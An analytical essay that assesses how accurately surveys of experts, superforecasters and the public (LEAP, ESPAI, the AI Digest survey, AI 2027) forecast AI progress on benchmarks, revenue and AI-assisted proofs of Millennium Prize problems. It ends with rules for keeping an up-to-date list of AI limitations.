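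The forecasting miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, is less striking than it looks because the hard subset is so small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that after the LEAP survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on that subset, the level that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the subset had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, which made three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than those four models combined.

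With 15 problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 points, so the model could easily have scored 20% or 47% by chance. But the question counts the best score, and the institute says it will resolve at 33% or higher regardless of results on later sets. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd reports 53% by the end of 2025, whereas he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. The benchmark's problems change over time and vary in difficulty, so we should check that both figures refer to the hard subset before comparing his 53% with the experts' 14%.

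The time-horizon forecast covered a much shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected a time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public expected 3. Before the survey closed, METR's May update put the time horizon above the public's figure and 18 minutes below the superforecasters', with almost eight months still to go. Todd had predicted about 6 hours, which needs only one more doubling, and in October he thought he was on track. He also says that AI reached 3 hours in April, perhaps because he uses the model's date rather than the date of METR's measurement.

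### Two Millennium problems in one autumn

The question about Millennium Prize Problems produced the largest surprise. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal AI system with the proof and includes a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The company started with about 100 AI agents and increased the number to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

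Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the result was controversial. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, and that OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute is important for deciding who gets credit, but it hardly affects LEAP's question because Buckmaster and Alpöge were using AI too.

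Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, raises the opposite issue. Nobody disputes that he worked with Claude, but LEAP's question also depends on how much Claude contributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and its written versions are longer than 250,000 pages, so LEAP's panel of mathematicians would have trouble judging Claude's contribution from the proof alone.

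The day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers found the argument valid.

Formal resolution of LEAP's question still depends on the Clay Institute and on how the organisers interpret their rules. If the answer for 2027 is yes, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score (the squared error of a probability, where 0 is perfect) of 0.9², or 0.81, and one who said 50% gets 0.25. One event can't show that 10% was unreasonable, since things with a 10% chance do happen. The experts also disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave chances above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

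The misses on mathematics also aren't independent. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly models would learn to reason would have forecast too low on FrontierMath, hard programming problems and the Millennium question.

### ESPAI's milestones

ESPAI's respondents were less accurate about the same event. In December 2024, their median forecast was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Respondents in the 2023 round had expected solving a Millennium problem to be among the last of 39 tasks that AI would achieve, along with proving publishable theorems and wiring a house. OpenAI's 377 results suggest that AI can now prove publishable theorems as well, although someone has to judge what is publishable.

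Respondents expected most of the other tasks much earlier. In 2023 they gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They gave building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model at least a 50% chance by 2028. Agents that usually finish three-hour programming tasks can plausibly do both, which would fit the forecast well, since an even chance by 2028 is compatible with arrival in 2026.

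The 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys shared 18 tasks, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 15 of them had later forecast dates in the recent surveys than in 2016. Researchers who answered in 2022 and 2023 thus seem to have thought the 2016 respondents too optimistic about most of these narrow tasks. The organisers kept every 2016 task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, so some of the later dates may be for tasks that AI could already do.

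Scoring only the long-range ESPAI and LEAP forecasts that events have settled by 2026 will turn up mostly underestimates of AI progress, even if the forecasters made equally many mistakes in both directions. A forecast for 2030 can already be proven too low, but not yet too high. A demonstration can prove that a task became feasible sooner than expected, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the task is infeasible, because a laboratory might be able to do it without having shown this publicly.

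### A survey with a fixed date

Forecasts for a date that has passed don't have this problem. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people for forecasts about the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. The last column shows how often people's 80% intervals contained the result.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
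| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

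The forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exactly right, three were too low and two were too high. Respondents' intervals contained the result about 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. The figure for OSWorld may be slightly off, because Epoch AI revised that result from 66.3% after publishing. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones.

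The respondents were not typical. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Although progress was fast, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored no better on the benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 study of its 2022 tournament found a clearer bias, as both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI performance on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The AI Digest's respondents were forecasting over a shorter period, and OpenAI announced o3's results while their survey was open. The median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

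### Where forecasters expected too much

Some respondents who gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified argued that AI companies compete on this benchmark and that scores usually climb fast once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. Together, the models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had solved all of these.

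The most detailed case of overestimated progress is AI 2027, the scenario of very fast progress mentioned earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something due after 12 months takes about 18. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%, which shortens the 18 months to 16. The estimate also depends on the averaging method. For the original data, counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

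Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's account. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was too high. He also judged that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

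Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had also expected too much of robust image classifiers. Perhaps the most instructive overestimate was of public concern. Some of the AI Digest's respondents thought that lost jobs and worries about safety would make technology a leading political issue within a year. Their knowledge of the models didn't help them forecast how other people would react to AI.

### Why the forecasts missed

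Out-of-date information accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14.4 billion error in the revenue forecast. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. Most of the remaining error arose because forecasters underestimated growth, as revenue rose almost fivefold.

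Experience with older models can mislead people in the same way. A year before his 2026 article, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks this was probably true at the time. But access to the newest model doesn't guarantee a good forecast. On 1 September OpenAI put its unreleased system to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, and the proof came within days. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown later said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

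Anchoring on present failures seems to explain more. On OSWorld, forecasters who gave low numbers tended to argue that language models were bad at handling images. They may have been right, but a system can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. On Cybench, several forecasters cited the difficulty of the problems instead of extending the existing trend. On OpenAI's rating of biological and chemical risk, the median forecaster put the chance of a rise at 30%, and many doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with basic training, and that is what happened.

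The errors on OSWorld and on biological risk matter most for forecasting from limitations. In both cases, people noticed a real weakness and wrongly assumed that the milestone required overcoming it. Before asking forecasters for dates, organisers could give a few engineers an hour to look for ways to pass the test without the missing ability. If the engineers find one, the organisers should change the test or tell the forecasters.

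Todd attributes his forecasting errors partly to measuring progress in percentage points. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so at the low end a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given what he knew, but he says his forecasts improved after he corrected both habits at the end of 2025.

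Forecasters may seem too pessimistic partly because survey organisers choose benchmarks on which scores are likely to rise. Organisers want hard tests that companies report, and those are the tests companies work on. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters also knew which benchmarks companies cared about, and on SWE-bench Verified they overestimated the effect of that attention. To find out how much selection matters, organisers could draw ten benchmarks at random from those published in a given year and ask for forecasts on all of them.

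People with better forecasting records may even have predicted AI progress in mathematics less accurately. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some members of the public. Among these people, those with worse records predicted somewhat faster progress on the Millennium question. The correlation was weak, and it could have arisen because careless forecasters give higher probabilities to everything. Still, people who forecast elections and wars learn that dramatic change is rare, and that lesson may not apply well to AI benchmarks.

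### Rules for revising the list

A list of limitations needs maintenance, and the record above suggests how to do it.

1. Date every limitation twice, with the month when someone first reported it and the month when someone last saw it happen. Record the model and its tools both times. An entry that nobody has confirmed for six months should carry a warning.
2. Retest the list whenever a new model sets a record on a related benchmark, and at least every three months. Use fresh cases as well as the old ones, which may have reached the training data.
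3. Decide in advance how many successes remove an item. If a model fails one time in five, it will still pass ten trials in a row about 11% of the time. For the engineer who wanted no more than one failure in 50, the organisers need about 150 trials without a failure to be 95% confident.
4. Record why an item leaves the list. A model may have passed the test, the item may duplicate another, nobody may be able to define it, or the target event may turn out not to need it. Only the first reason is evidence of progress. When de Neufville withdrew his claim about forecasting, he quoted the old claim, said why he had believed it, and gave the results that changed his mind, including that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition. He also disclosed that he works with a company that makes such agents. An entry in the list could follow the same pattern.
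5. Never rewrite an item after a model passes it. If experts say that the test missed the point, add their new version as a separate item with its own date. Otherwise "causal reasoning" could stay on the list for decades while its meaning changed every year.
6. Score all forecasts on fixed dates, including those for milestones that haven't arrived. Use only the tiers, problem sets and evaluators named in the question.
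7. When a result falls outside most people's 80% intervals, ask the panel again about every milestone that depends on the same assumption. FrontierMath's rise in 2026 was a reason to reopen the Millennium question before September. Ask once more a few months later, because people can overreact to a single result, as some did to o3.

LEAP already does some of this by repeating questions to the same people. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups answered before either Millennium proof. Most of them had thought such a proof unlikely, so asking them again now would show how much it changes their other forecasts.
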